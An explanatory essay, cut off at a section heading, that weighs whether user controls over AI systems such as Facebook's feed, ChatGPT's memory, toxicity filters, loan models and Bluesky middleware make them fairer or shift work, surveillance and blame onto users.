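# User-driven personalisation of AI systems: whether it improves fairness or shifts harm onto individuals

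## What users can adjust, and what fairness means here

User-driven personalisation is any change in how an AI system behaves for one person that results from that person's own settings, instructions, corrections or choice to share information. Examples include asking a social media app for fewer celebrity videos and telling a chatbot to keep its answers short. Facebook, Instagram and ChatGPT offer such controls, and researchers have tried them on models that predict who will repay a loan.

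People disagree about whether user-driven personalisation makes AI fairer. Supporters point out that no single setting suits everyone. Critics reply that individuals take on work, risk and blame that used to belong to the company, and that other people are affected by settings they never chose. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people having different products in mind or using "fair" to mean different things.

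### A feed, a chatbot and a loan model

Facebook's feed is the output of a recommender system, software that selects and orders posts for each user. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, the software collects public posts, gathers signals about the user, predicts what she will do with each post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted value at the top. The predictions include how long she will look at a post, whether she will share it, and whether she will take a screenshot of it. Most of the inputs are implicit signals, which the system infers from behaviour, such as how many seconds she has spent on posts about a given topic.

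She can also send explicit signals, which are preferences she states on purpose. Pressing "Show more" or "Show less" under a post temporarily raises or lowers the ranking of that post and others like it. Since October 2026 she can describe what she wants in ordinary language, through a feature called "Your Algorithm". Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). The feed also uses shared attributes, such as age or location, which a person provides without requesting any particular content. A Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians that location and demographic information are feed signals (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

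All of this changes which posts appear and in what order, but Meta decides which controls exist. Its *User Control* lists about twenty, from a filter for unwanted words to a switch for political content. But when Instagram brought Your Algorithm to its main feed in June 2026, users could not ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Meta does offer a favourites feed and a chronological feed, but users have to switch to them. Meta also sets the default, which on Facebook's Home tab includes suggested posts that the software ranks by its own predictions.

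ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, keeps a user profile, a store of facts about a person that it uses when answering. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the profile draws on custom instructions, which are standing guidance the user writes, and saved memories, which are details she asks ChatGPT to keep or that it stores unprompted because they look useful. It can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, gives an example of an implicit signal. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when she later asks what to have for lunch. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of ChatGPT, illustrates how a user's name, a shared attribute, can enter memory either because she states it outright or because it comes up in passing.

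A chatbot's adaptation to a user can be shallow or deep. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes adapting to a person's taste in style, to facts about her, and to her values or ideology. Style is the simplest case. For example, OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a warmth menu with three settings, More, Default and Less. This is a clear example of a user-set parameter, a value that the user picks and that governs the system's behaviour. OpenAI still decides that there are three settings and how warm "Default" is. It also turned memory on by default, as Popular Science notes. Its software selects which stored facts affect a given answer, and the summary that users can inspect may omit some of those facts.

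The loan model comes from an experiment by Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. They trained it on 70,000 past cases from a public credit dataset to predict which clients would have difficulty paying, and so which applications to accept. They showed 1,000 of its decisions to 58 people with no background in AI. Each participant chose some applications, marked the decisions as fair or unfair, and could change how much weight the model gave to attributes such as income or car ownership. When someone called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed the outcome and added the case to the training data. They retrained a global model on everyone's corrections and a separate personal model for each participant.

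The retrained models received only explicit signals. The website logged clicks and filters, but the researchers used those logs only for analysis. The data also included age, gender and marital status, but these described the applicants, not the person making the corrections. This setup differs greatly from the feed and the chatbot because participants adjusted what would happen to somebody else, whereas a Facebook user adjusts her own feed. The researchers acted as the provider, the body that builds the system. They chose the dataset, reduced it to 49 attributes and decided how a correction would enter the model. Participants could not add a missing attribute or have the model predict something other than trouble with payments.

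Providers almost never let users change the objective a system optimises. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a personalised system as a rule that takes in a user's preferences and the context, and returns the action that scores highest on some measure of success. That measure is revenue for advertising, sustained engagement for recommendations, and how easily people reach information for search. A user who edits her interests changes an input to this rule but not the measure of success.

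Their formula for explicit preferences shows the same split on a small scale. It uses a list of qualities an answer can have, such as technical detail and brevity. The user's preference for each quality is a number from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), with 0 for indifference. The system rates each possible answer on the same qualities, multiplies each rating by the matching preference and adds the results. Suppose answer X rates 0.9 on detail and 0.2 on brevity, while answer Y rates 0.2 on detail and 0.9 on brevity. A user with preferences of 0.8 for detail and 0 for brevity gets X, which scores 0.72 against 0.16 for Y. A user with preferences of −0.5 for detail and 0.6 for brevity gets Y, which scores 0.44 against −0.33 for X.

 

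Each user supplied her own numbers for the qualities, but the provider chose which qualities to list and built the system that rates the answers. A user who wants a chatbot to challenge her more often cannot set that preference if "challenge" is not on the list.

### Asked for, and done to the user

A feed can change because someone lingered over a video, even though they never asked it to. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, treated this as a real problem in a June 2026 essay, reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He thinks people are uneasy about social media partly because they sense that "the experience is happening to them rather than being shaped by them". Mosseri was promoting a product that gives users a say in their feeds, so he had an interest in drawing this distinction, but it is a good one.

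Products still blur the distinction between explicit and inferred preferences, partly because explicit feedback is scarce. Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples but reveal preferences indirectly, while "Show more" and "Show less" are direct but supply far fewer data points. A feed that relied only on explicit signals would have little information about anyone who rarely uses those controls.

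The two kinds of signal also influence each other. Your Algorithm opens with an editable list of interests that Facebook has inferred from the user's behaviour. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a topic she adds gets extra weight only for a limited period. Facebook's software also predicts how likely a user is to press "Show more", partly from her earlier presses, so her requests also serve as behavioural data.

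Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise both posts and advertisements. In the company's example, a person who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta excludes some topics from ad targeting, including health and religious views. This is a borderline case of user-driven personalisation, for which a useful test is whether the person intended the change. The hiker chose to share the information, but she shared it to get an answer about hiking.

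### Three senses of fairness

Group fairness requires that a system's outcomes or errors not differ too much between groups such as men and women. Before anyone corrected the loan model, it accepted the least favoured age group less than half as often as the most favoured one. The equivalent worry for a chatbot is that two people who ask the same thing get different answers because of what their names suggest about them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* notes that such differences could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user notices one.

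Fairness can also mean good service for people whom the standard system serves badly. Guan and colleagues model the standard chatbot as an average over what each user would prefer. If 90 users in 100 want one style of answer and 10 want another, an average of that kind gives the 90 their style nine times in ten and the 10 theirs one time in ten. Everyone has had identical treatment, and the minority has had a worse product. The real average may not even cover the users, since Kirk and colleagues found that developers typically relied on fewer than a hundred paid raters, mostly in the United States. (They call this "implicit personalisation", which has nothing to do with implicit signals.)

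The remaining sense of fairness concerns who does the work of making a system behave and who answers for it when it does not. Kirk and colleagues list the effort of giving feedback among the risks of personalisation and call it "a form of extractive volunteer labour". To remove one remembered fact from ChatGPT, for example, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it and any file that contains it, correct the memory summary, and disconnect an app. Blame also shifts to users, though this is harder to see. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), an earlier loan study, warns that learning from users is "only as good as the input the end-user provides". That is true, but a company could also use it to excuse itself.

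One setting can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A woman who gets abusive comments on Instagram can list the words she wants hidden. This improves the experience of someone the default served badly, but she has to write the list, and a user who gets no abuse does not. A user who tells a chatbot her name and circumstances may get answers that fit her better, but the software then has the information it would need to treat her according to a stereotype. Changes can also make a system fairer between some groups and less fair between others. On one measure in the loan experiment, almost all participants' corrections narrowed the gap between men and women, while most widened the gaps by age and marital status.

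### Whose outcomes count

Fairness to the user is the obvious concern, and often the main one. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* focuses on users because they are present in every conversation, and because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

When people's personal choices and corrections shape a shared system, they also affect users who never touched a control. When the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use a person's chats and remembered details to improve models that everybody uses. The global loan model similarly combined 58 people's ideas of fairness into one set of decisions.

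Third parties are people affected by a system whose settings they did not choose, whether or not they use it themselves. Examples include loan applicants and job candidates whose résumés an employer screens with a chatbot. If a bank gave each loan officer a personal model, as Taka and colleagues gave each participant, one officer could approve an applicant whom another would reject, and each could sincerely regard the result as fair.

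Both sides can accept nearly all of this. They disagree about whether personal control gives users a real say in how the system treats them and others, or leaves them with the work and the blame while the provider keeps the most important decisions.

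## The case that user control makes AI fairer

Supporters of user control point out that somebody always decides how an AI system behaves. When a company picks one setting for everyone, it relies on the judgment of a fairly small group, and everyone who disagrees has to accept the result. Supporters conclude that users should make this decision themselves, or at least choose who makes it for them.

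### The default already suits somebody

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of which replies are good. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did it. Paid workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. Anthropic trained a second model to predict these picks, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly. The workers' idea of a good reply therefore shaped the replies later users got.

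Early on, about 20 US-based workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic left them largely to their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

Kirk and colleagues cite this figure in their 2023 paper, along with an OpenAI project in which five contractors produced half the data. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In their view, the standard chatbot is already personalised, but to its raters and the developers who instructed them. They also point to signs of a slant in the results. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's WebGPT what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western and American customs.

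These numbers are old, and Anthropic's workforce changed during the project. A company could also respond by hiring more raters from more places, without giving users any controls. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that one set of preferences cannot serve hundreds of millions of users who often want incompatible things. They compare the default to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build better than others, and personalisation to a suit made for its wearer.

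They also express the idea mathematically. A language model normally gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the conversation so far, p(next word | words so far). Personalisation adds the user, giving p(next word | words so far, user). Two people who type the same thing can then get different replies.

### When users want different cut-offs

A better pool of raters would solve the problem only where there is one right answer to find. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on which of two replies was better only about 63% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%. Some of that disagreement may have been error, since workers often preferred replies with broken web links. But two people who know all the same facts can still have different preferences, for example about how much swearing they want to see. Any shared setting then imposes one person's preference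 on the other, or a compromise on both.

In an invented example, a filter scores 100 comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, with the scores spread evenly, and hides everything above a cut-off. Of 100 users, 70 are cautious and want to hide everything above 0.4. The other 30 are tolerant and want to hide only what scores above 0.8. An error occurs each time the filter shows a user a comment they wanted to avoid or hides one they wanted to see.

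| Cut-off | Errors per cautious user | Errors per tolerant user | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 for everyone | 40 | 0 | 2,800 |
| 0.4 or 0.8, as each user prefers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that wanted the fewest errors overall would choose a cut-off of 0.4, but all 1,200 errors would then affect the 30 tolerant users. A compromise of 0.6 treats the groups more equally but produces more errors, and only personal cut-offs avoid these errors for both groups.

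The zeros depend on users picking the cut-off that suits them and on the scores being right. A tolerant user who mistakenly sets 0.5 loses 30 comments she wanted, instead of the 20 she would have lost at a shared 0.6. Scores can also be wrong. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave 0.83 to the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!", although everyone who rated it found it harmless. A cautious user could see that comment only by also letting in every insult with a lower score.

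Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. The best single Perspective toxicity cut-off for everyone matched people's wishes 37% of the time. When the researchers fitted a separate cut-off to each person, the average match rose to 68%, and 71.5% of participants did better than under the shared one. Fitting cut-offs to demographic groups, such as age bands, raised the match to 44% at most. This favours leaving the choice to individuals, because a person's age or gender is a poor guide to the filter they would want.

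However, the gain from personal cut-offs is smaller than it looks. The researchers chose cut-offs using the F1 score, which gives a filter credit for catching unwanted comments but none for leaving welcome ones alone. The shared filter that scored best hid most of the comments. The reported figures imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, not far below the 68% for personal cut-offs. The researchers also deliberately included many comments that people disagree about, and they describe no test of the personal cut-offs on new comments. They calculated every cut-off from the ratings, so no participant chose one.

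Preferences about chatbots seem to vary similarly. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) uses the chatbot replies people rated poorly to estimate how sensitive they are to insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity, and finds wide differences between users. Those estimates also rely on Perspective's scores, so its mistakes carry over.

### Choosing who chooses

With personal settings, the company still decides which options users have. Supporters of middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf, want to change that. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) object mainly to the power of a handful of companies, which shape what billions of people see and whose leaders users cannot vote out. Those companies also write rules for communities with very different norms. *Value Alignment of Social Media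 Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes one resulting error, in which platforms mistake posts for hate speech when people from minority groups quote racist language to condemn it.

With middleware, a user could subscribe to a feed run by a newspaper, a church or a sports magazine. She would only need to find someone whose judgment she trusts, without having to understand ranking or adjust anything herself. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, already works partly like this. Independent groups label posts, for instance as "gore", and each user decides whether to hide those posts, see a warning first, or ignore the label.

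Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket in 2025, points out that any single algorithm has to put some contested aims, such as accuracy, privacy or inclusiveness, ahead of others, and many users would have ordered them differently. This case for user control therefore holds even if engagement is not a bad goal. But Singh doubts that a free market in middleware would stay competitive, because platforms can cut off outside developers. Block Party, an anti-harassment tool for Twitter, went on indefinite hiatus after Twitter, now X, began charging for access. Singh wants the law to guarantee developers access, ban platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms, and give users, publishers and advertisers stronger rights in case a few middleware firms come to dominate anyway.

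Bluesky offers some evidence that when a platform opens up, outsiders can run a personalised feed cheaply, at least on a network of its size. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) describes an independent feed that runs on a gaming PC in its creator's living room and serves around 72,000 people. It recommends posts that were popular with people who liked the same things as the user. Building a feed may also get easier. *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on an app that uses Anthropic's Claude to help people make feeds, though it launched by invitation only.

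Most of these feeds have almost no audience. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of them, using likes to estimate subscribers because Bluesky publishes no subscriber figures. The median feed had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Unpaid hobbyists do most of the work on the feeds, and they have less complete data on clicks and views than Bluesky does, although Bluesky has begun to share some.

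The living-room feed has since become the most-liked custom feed on the network. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that the old centralised, personalised algorithm is returning in a new form. That seems a little harsh, since users chose the feed and can leave it. But switching to a different ranker hasn't given them much say over how it ranks.

Some evidence suggests that having a choice of algorithms helps people with unusual tastes. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which this choice benefited both consumers and niche providers, but it also cites warnings that it could worsen filter bubbles.

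### A menu of 78 values

Alexandria, a browser extension for X, lets users reorder their feeds by the values that posts express. To build it, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025, *Alexandria*) gathered 145 values from six academic lists, including psychological surveys and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped values that software could not detect in a single post and merged those that tended to appear together. This left 78 values, including "Wisdom", "Tolerance" and "Cheerful".

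Like Guan and colleagues' formula for chatbot answers, the extension scores posts with a weighted sum, using weights between −1 and 1 that the user sets. It collects about 70 posts from her feed, and a language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each value she has chosen. If she gives "Wisdom" a weight of 1 and "Spam" a weight of −0.5, a post rated 2 for wisdom and 0 for spam scores 2, while a post rated 1 for wisdom and 2 for spam scores 0 and ranks lower.

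In interviews with 12 people, ten preferred the full library to a list from a single source. Everyone tried the single list first, so practice with the tool may explain some of that preference. In a separate experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full library and the others had one of the six lists. Most of the 78 values appealed to only a minority of the 44, but even the least popular appealed to nearly a third. People with a single list that included "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the full library found closer matches for what they wanted, such as "Tolerance" or "Broadminded". If so, the single lists had led people to choose settings that only roughly fitted them.

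The participants also agreed on many things. On average, they wanted more wisdom and less spam, which a better default could give them without any controls.

The experiment lasted only ten minutes per person and measured which values people selected, not whether their feeds served them better. The language model correctly judged whether a post expressed a value at all about 81% of the time. The extension could only reorder posts that X's algorithm had already picked. The researchers also had to drop "Diversity of Content" from the list because no single post can be diverse, so users could not ask for a more varied feed.

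### From an unfair default to a better setting

There is good evidence that one setting serves some people badly, but much less on whether users would find a better one. In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues set out risks as well as benefits. They do not claim that personalisation gives people what they would endorse on reflection, especially when the system learns from behaviour. Co-author Bertie Vidgen said in an Oxford Internet Institute press release that personalised models "feel like an obvious win", but that this is "true only up to a point".

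Supporters can reply that control matters even when it does not improve the result. Kirk and colleagues count autonomy and participation among the benefits of personalisation, and someone who picks a slightly worse filter has still had a say in how the system treats her. That is a good reason to offer controls, but it does not excuse a bad default, because many people may never change it. Hogg and colleagues accept that most users might not look for middleware.

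The argument also does not deal with people affected by someone else's choice. The table in the toxicity example includes only errors that affect readers and leaves out the people the comments are about. Suppose someone posts abuse about a woman along with her home address. She can set a strict filter and never see the post, but other people can still read her address. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that hiding harmful content from its target does little good while others can still see it.

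## The case that user control shifts work and blame onto individuals

Critics of user control can accept that every default suits some people better than others, but they object to giving users the job of correcting this. When a company adds a slider, critics expect that users will do unpaid work, be monitored more closely and be blamed when something goes wrong, while the company keeps most of its power.

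Some of these worries come from people who also see the appeal of personalisation. In their 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues matched the benefits they expected from personalised chatbots with risks:

| Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|
| Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a result | Effort: time spent giving the system feedback |
| Utility: answers that fit the user's needs | Over-reliance, and reinforcement of the user's biases |
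| Autonomy: more say over how the model behaves | Profiling: assumptions the user never agreed to |
| Empathy and companionship | Treating the system as human, and giving up privacy |
| Inclusion of people the standard model serves badly | Unequal access to the technology |
| Representation of diverse values | Polarisation |
| Wider participation in shaping models | Malicious use |
| Higher productivity | Lost jobs |

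People become more over-reliant on a chatbot when it works well, and they put in the most effort when it works badly and they have to keep correcting it. Kirk and colleagues listed these risks before public chatbots offered much personalisation, so the list was a forecast and doesn't show how common each harm is.

### The work of choosing

In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering abuse out of voice chat in video games. It had a slider for each type of abuse, such as misogyny. The reaction was heated, and one Twitter user asked, "Why would the onus be on the user to do the filtering?" Another, a trans woman, welcomed the tool because she was tired of muting people one by one.

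*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explored this disagreement in interviews with 24 active social media users. Participants tried four controls on a mock feed of 30 comments: an on-off switch for toxicity, a word filter and two five-level sliders. One slider removed the most toxic comments first, while the other removed toxic comments at random, five at a time, so a mild insult could disappear before a threat.

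People understood the word filter easily but found it tedious to fill in. One woman said it was a lot of work to think of every offensive word, and she felt very uncomfortable typing a racial slur to block it. The sliders needed less typing but more guesswork, because participants could not tell what "toxic" covered or how one level differed from the next. The researchers used only comments whose toxicity earlier raters had largely agreed on. Real feeds also contain comments whose toxicity people disagree about, so the controls would probably be harder to set up there.

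Some participants did not want the work of choosing settings. One, who used social media to unwind at lunch, objected to doing design work for free when "this is supposed to be fun!" Two thought platforms should pay users for these choices, because the choices also help train the platforms' software. Yet many were willing to spend time on settings, partly because they doubted that any site-wide policy would match their tastes. Jhaver and colleagues chose participants who seemed likely to benefit from such tools, so typical users may be less willing to spend that time.

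For some people, even finding a setting takes work. Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, watched 15 blind and low-vision people use safety tools on Facebook and X. Nine could not find the controls for unblocking an account or reducing sensitive content. On Facebook, searching the settings for "unblock" returned nothing, because the search recognised only "block". Reaching a deeply nested option could take thirty or more actions. Only two of the 15 had ever reported or blocked anyone, so practice might make the tools somewhat easier to use.

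Supporters of user control can reply that the labour is shrinking, because people can now describe what they want in ordinary language. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* with 37 non-programmers. Each participant labelled 100 YouTube comments to record their preferences, then had up to 15 minutes with each of three ways to build a filter: labelling examples, writing rules, and writing instructions for a language model. Writing instructions generally produced better filters in less time. The filters were better mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But these filters often stopped improving within five minutes, and some participants resorted to pasting in examples or writing instructions that looked like rules.

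Language models seem to make it easier to start personalising a system than to finish. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a field study of a tool that turns a written description into a Bluesky feed. Its 15 participants, nearly all academics, used the tool for a median of 11 days and manually regenerated their feeds between 2 and 16 times each. Regenerating a feed is not necessarily a burden, since some people enjoy tinkering. In *Pilot* (2025), Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan had ten people compare three versions of another feed-building tool. They found that the versions with more controls did not necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what a change had done and fix it.

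Users could also hand the job to someone else. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, proposes that the law remove obstacles to outside helpers, such as the access barriers Block Party faced. The law would then have to ensure that these helpers are loyal to the user. Consumer law has traditionally expected the same conduct from a helper as from a seller. Users would still have to find a helper, but that is a smaller task than learning how a ranking system works.

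Taking controls away would not get rid of the work, because people who attract abuse already spend time muting, reporting and avoiding others. A decent filter would reduce that work, even if it took an evening to set up. Two of Jhaver and colleagues' participants had quit Twitter after seeing too much harmful content, and one of them had relied on social media for news.

### Measuring yourself

König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, raises an objection that would apply even if adjusting settings took no time. A recommender system works towards goals that someone has expressed as numbers, such as how much weight to give popularity or variety. To make the system serve her, a user has to work out what she wants in the same terms. She usually cannot know this in advance, so she tries different settings and sees which results she is comfortable with.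 König compares this to "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves".

One of his examples is an assistant that looks for meeting requests in a person's email. Suppose it offers two settings, with these invented results over a month:

| Setting | Meetings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 30 |
| Quiet | 10 | 6 |

With the cautious setting, the user misses eight fewer meetings but gets 24 more false alarms. By choosing it, she reveals that she would accept at least three false alarms to avoid missing one meeting. She may never have thought about her inbox that way, and the assistant's provider can now record her preference.

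König worries that this happens inside businesses that make money from data about people. Users ask for control partly because they do not trust a system that watches them, and using the control gives the system more information about them. This already happens when people press "Show more" on Facebook. But how much the company learns depends on how it handles the settings. It would learn nothing from a word filter that stayed on the user's phone.

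People also cannot avoid the problem by declining to state their preferences. König considers software that would learn people's values by watching their behaviour. They would not have to measure themselves, but the system would still build a profile of them, and it might learn to indulge habits they would like to break.

The self-examination can also be useful in itself. König describes a study in which people helped to design an algorithm for sharing out donated food, deciding, for example, how much a district's poverty should count compared with the travel time to get there. Some realised that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and scoring each factor helped them reconcile their beliefs. König accepts that people can reach more considered preferences this way, though he doubts that many would adjust a feed to reflect on their values. That seems right, but working out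 what you want is part of making almost any choice. His stronger objection concerns the company that keeps the answers.

### Whose mistake it looks like

König also argues that once people can adjust a system, even someone who leaves the default alone has chosen its trade-offs. This is a harsh basis for blame, because a person who never found the setting has not made a choice in any useful sense. When a Facebook panel opened to one of Hosamane and colleagues' participants but his screen reader failed to move to it, he at first thought the mistake was his own. Another participant avoided moderation settings because she had heard that doing something wrong could put her in "Facebook prison".

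Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that AI companies encourage this way of thinking. One example is the small notice telling ChatGPT users to check important information. In their view, the notice makes checking the users' job, while the chatbot's confident tone discourages them from doing it.

Maitra and colleagues make a similar complaint about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Later that year he announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT, including plans to allow erotica for verified adults. He said the earlier limits reflected caution about mental health but burdened the many users who had no such problems. Maitra and colleagues read this as shifting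 blame from the company that introduced the risks onto users.

This reading goes further than the quoted words, since Altman did not say that anyone harmed would be at fault. But he did divide users into those with mental health problems and those without. A company that designs its product for people without such problems may find it easy to explain any harm by saying that the person had them.

Maitra and colleagues hold users partly responsible, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from a chatbot. But they worry mainly that talk of personal responsibility leaves less room for discussion of regulation. Their evidence comes from debates about climate change, and they offer no comparable evidence about AI.

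*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the way someone tells a story affects how much responsibility people assign to the user. In its experiments, people rated how far a human user and an AI had caused an outcome. When the researchers added a developer to the story, ratings of the user's role fell, while judgments of the AI hardly changed. A company that keeps itself out of the story might therefore leave its users with more of the blame. However, the developer in these experiments had either ignored evaluation results for the sake of profit or never run any evaluations. People might be less ready to blame a company whose only failing was a confusing menu.

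The blame argument is much weaker if companies keep protecting people who never change a setting. Jhaver and colleagues conclude that platforms still need to moderate even when they offer personal moderation tools. They want sensible defaults because some people will not change their settings and others lack the skills to. They also warn that leaving everything to users could widen the gap between those who can configure the tools and those who cannot. Most of their participants also thought platforms should remove the worst content for everyone. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) similarly gives platforms responsibility for harms with wide consequences, such as coordinated manipulation and targeted harassment, and lets users decide how to handle much of the rest.

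It is less clear that companies will keep to that. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that platforms may leave up more borderline posts once people can filter them, which the researchers see as a possible gain for free speech. Hosamane and colleagues point to Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would rely more on user reports and focus its automated systems on illegal content and the most serious violations. This is the kind of shift that critics fear, although reporting a post is different from choosing a personal setting, and nothing shows that Meta made the change because users had more controls. One blind user asked, "Isn't it their job?" when Facebook's reporting form required him to decide whether a post was harassment or hate speech.

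Many people would rather do part of that job themselves. Jhaver and colleagues cite a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for dealing with hate speech. The majority was narrow, and a large minority did not say they wanted this responsibility.

### Control without power

Privacy scholars made a similar argument before chatbots became popular. Hartzog (2019), in *The Case Against Idealising Control*, called the control people get online "illusory, overwhelming, and myopic". He wanted lawmakers to limit what data companies collect and how they use it, require them to delete data, and impose duties of care and loyalty that users cannot sign away.

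Sylvain (2024), in *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control*, applies much the same reasoning to middleware. He calls the campaign for it laudable but mostly speculative, and says it relies on a disproven theory that consumers can control their online experiences. He prefers enforceable restrictions on how companies design their services and track people. Tyler (2026), in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, reports on a debate in which Sylvain argued that platforms know much that their users do not, and exploit that gap when deciding what to show them. In his view, treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now".

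Supporters of middleware reject the charge that they ignore the structure of the industry. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) presents middleware as itself a structural reform, because it would bring competition to ranking. Singh and Sylvain seem to have different structures in mind. Under Singh's plan, a newspaper could rank a person's Facebook feed, but that alone would not stop Facebook from recording what they read. Sylvain's restrictions could limit that recording and still leave Facebook in charge of the ranking.

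A government could do both. Sylvain fears that enthusiasm for the first will distract reformers from the second. At the same debate, Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution", but thought it could help build support for wider reform by showing people that things could be different. There is little evidence for either prediction.

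*Information Privacy and the Critique of Control* offers another defence of control, one that does not depend on changing the industry. It accepts that consent forms work badly, but argues that feeling in control is essential to people's autonomy and sense of self. However, a company can create that feeling without giving users any real control, so a control has to change something to count as fairer treatment. König mentions research suggesting that even placebo controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied.

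*Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* argues that even real control would not be enough to ensure fairness. Post-userism is the view that designers should consider everyone a system affects, not only its user. The chapter argues that fairness is about how benefits and harms fall across different people, so a system that serves its user perfectly can still be unfair.

Its main example is a recruiter who uses a recommender system to find candidates. Perhaps without noticing, she interacts mostly with men's profiles. The software treats this as a preference and shows her more men, which leads her to interact with even more of them. The system succeeds if judged purely as personalisation. The recruiter never asked for male candidates, so an explicit setting might help her notice the pattern and correct it. It would also let a recruiter who wanted only men find them more efficiently.

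The chapter proposes limiting personalisation even for a single user, by guaranteeing some diversity across protected groups in every list of candidates. The recruiter would need to know about this rule in advance. Music calls for a looser rule, because any number of people can play the same song. A streaming service that wants to give different groups of artists fair exposure overall could still let a listener with narrow tastes keep them. Jobs are limited, so software that shows a desirable job more often to a disadvantaged group may have to show it less often to everyone else, and those users are unlikely to choose that setting for themselves.

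## Whether people make predictive models fairer when they adjust them

Loan decisions offer a fairly direct way to test whether user control makes AI fairer. Each decision is a yes or a no, so researchers can let people correct a model and then count how many applicants it accepts from each group. In three such experiments, people recruited online narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. Most improvements were small, and showing people the effects of their corrections did not reliably help.

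### Three measures of the same gap

The experiments relied mainly on three measures of group fairness. To see how they differ, suppose that 100 older and 100 younger people apply for loans, and that the lender somehow knows who would repay. These results are invented:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 72 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Would not repay | 20 | 50 |
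| Would not repay, but accepted | 8 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| All accepted | 80 | 40 |

The demographic parity ratio is the lowest acceptance rate of any group divided by the highest. Here it is 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, and equal rates would give 1. A common rule of thumb from US law is that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates among people who would repay, which is 90% − 70%, or 0.20. The average odds difference is the average of that gap and the gap among people who would not repay. The second gap is 40% − 10%, or 0.30, so the average odds difference is 0.25. The ideal value of both measures is 0.

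A lender that accepted everyone who would repay and nobody else would accept 80 older and 50 younger people. It would score perfectly on both differences, which would be 0, but fail on the ratio, which would be only 0.63. To reach 0.8, it would have to accept 14 younger people who would not repay or refuse 18 older people who would. Someone who thinks loans should go to whoever can repay them could reasonably object to either.

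### A split down the middle

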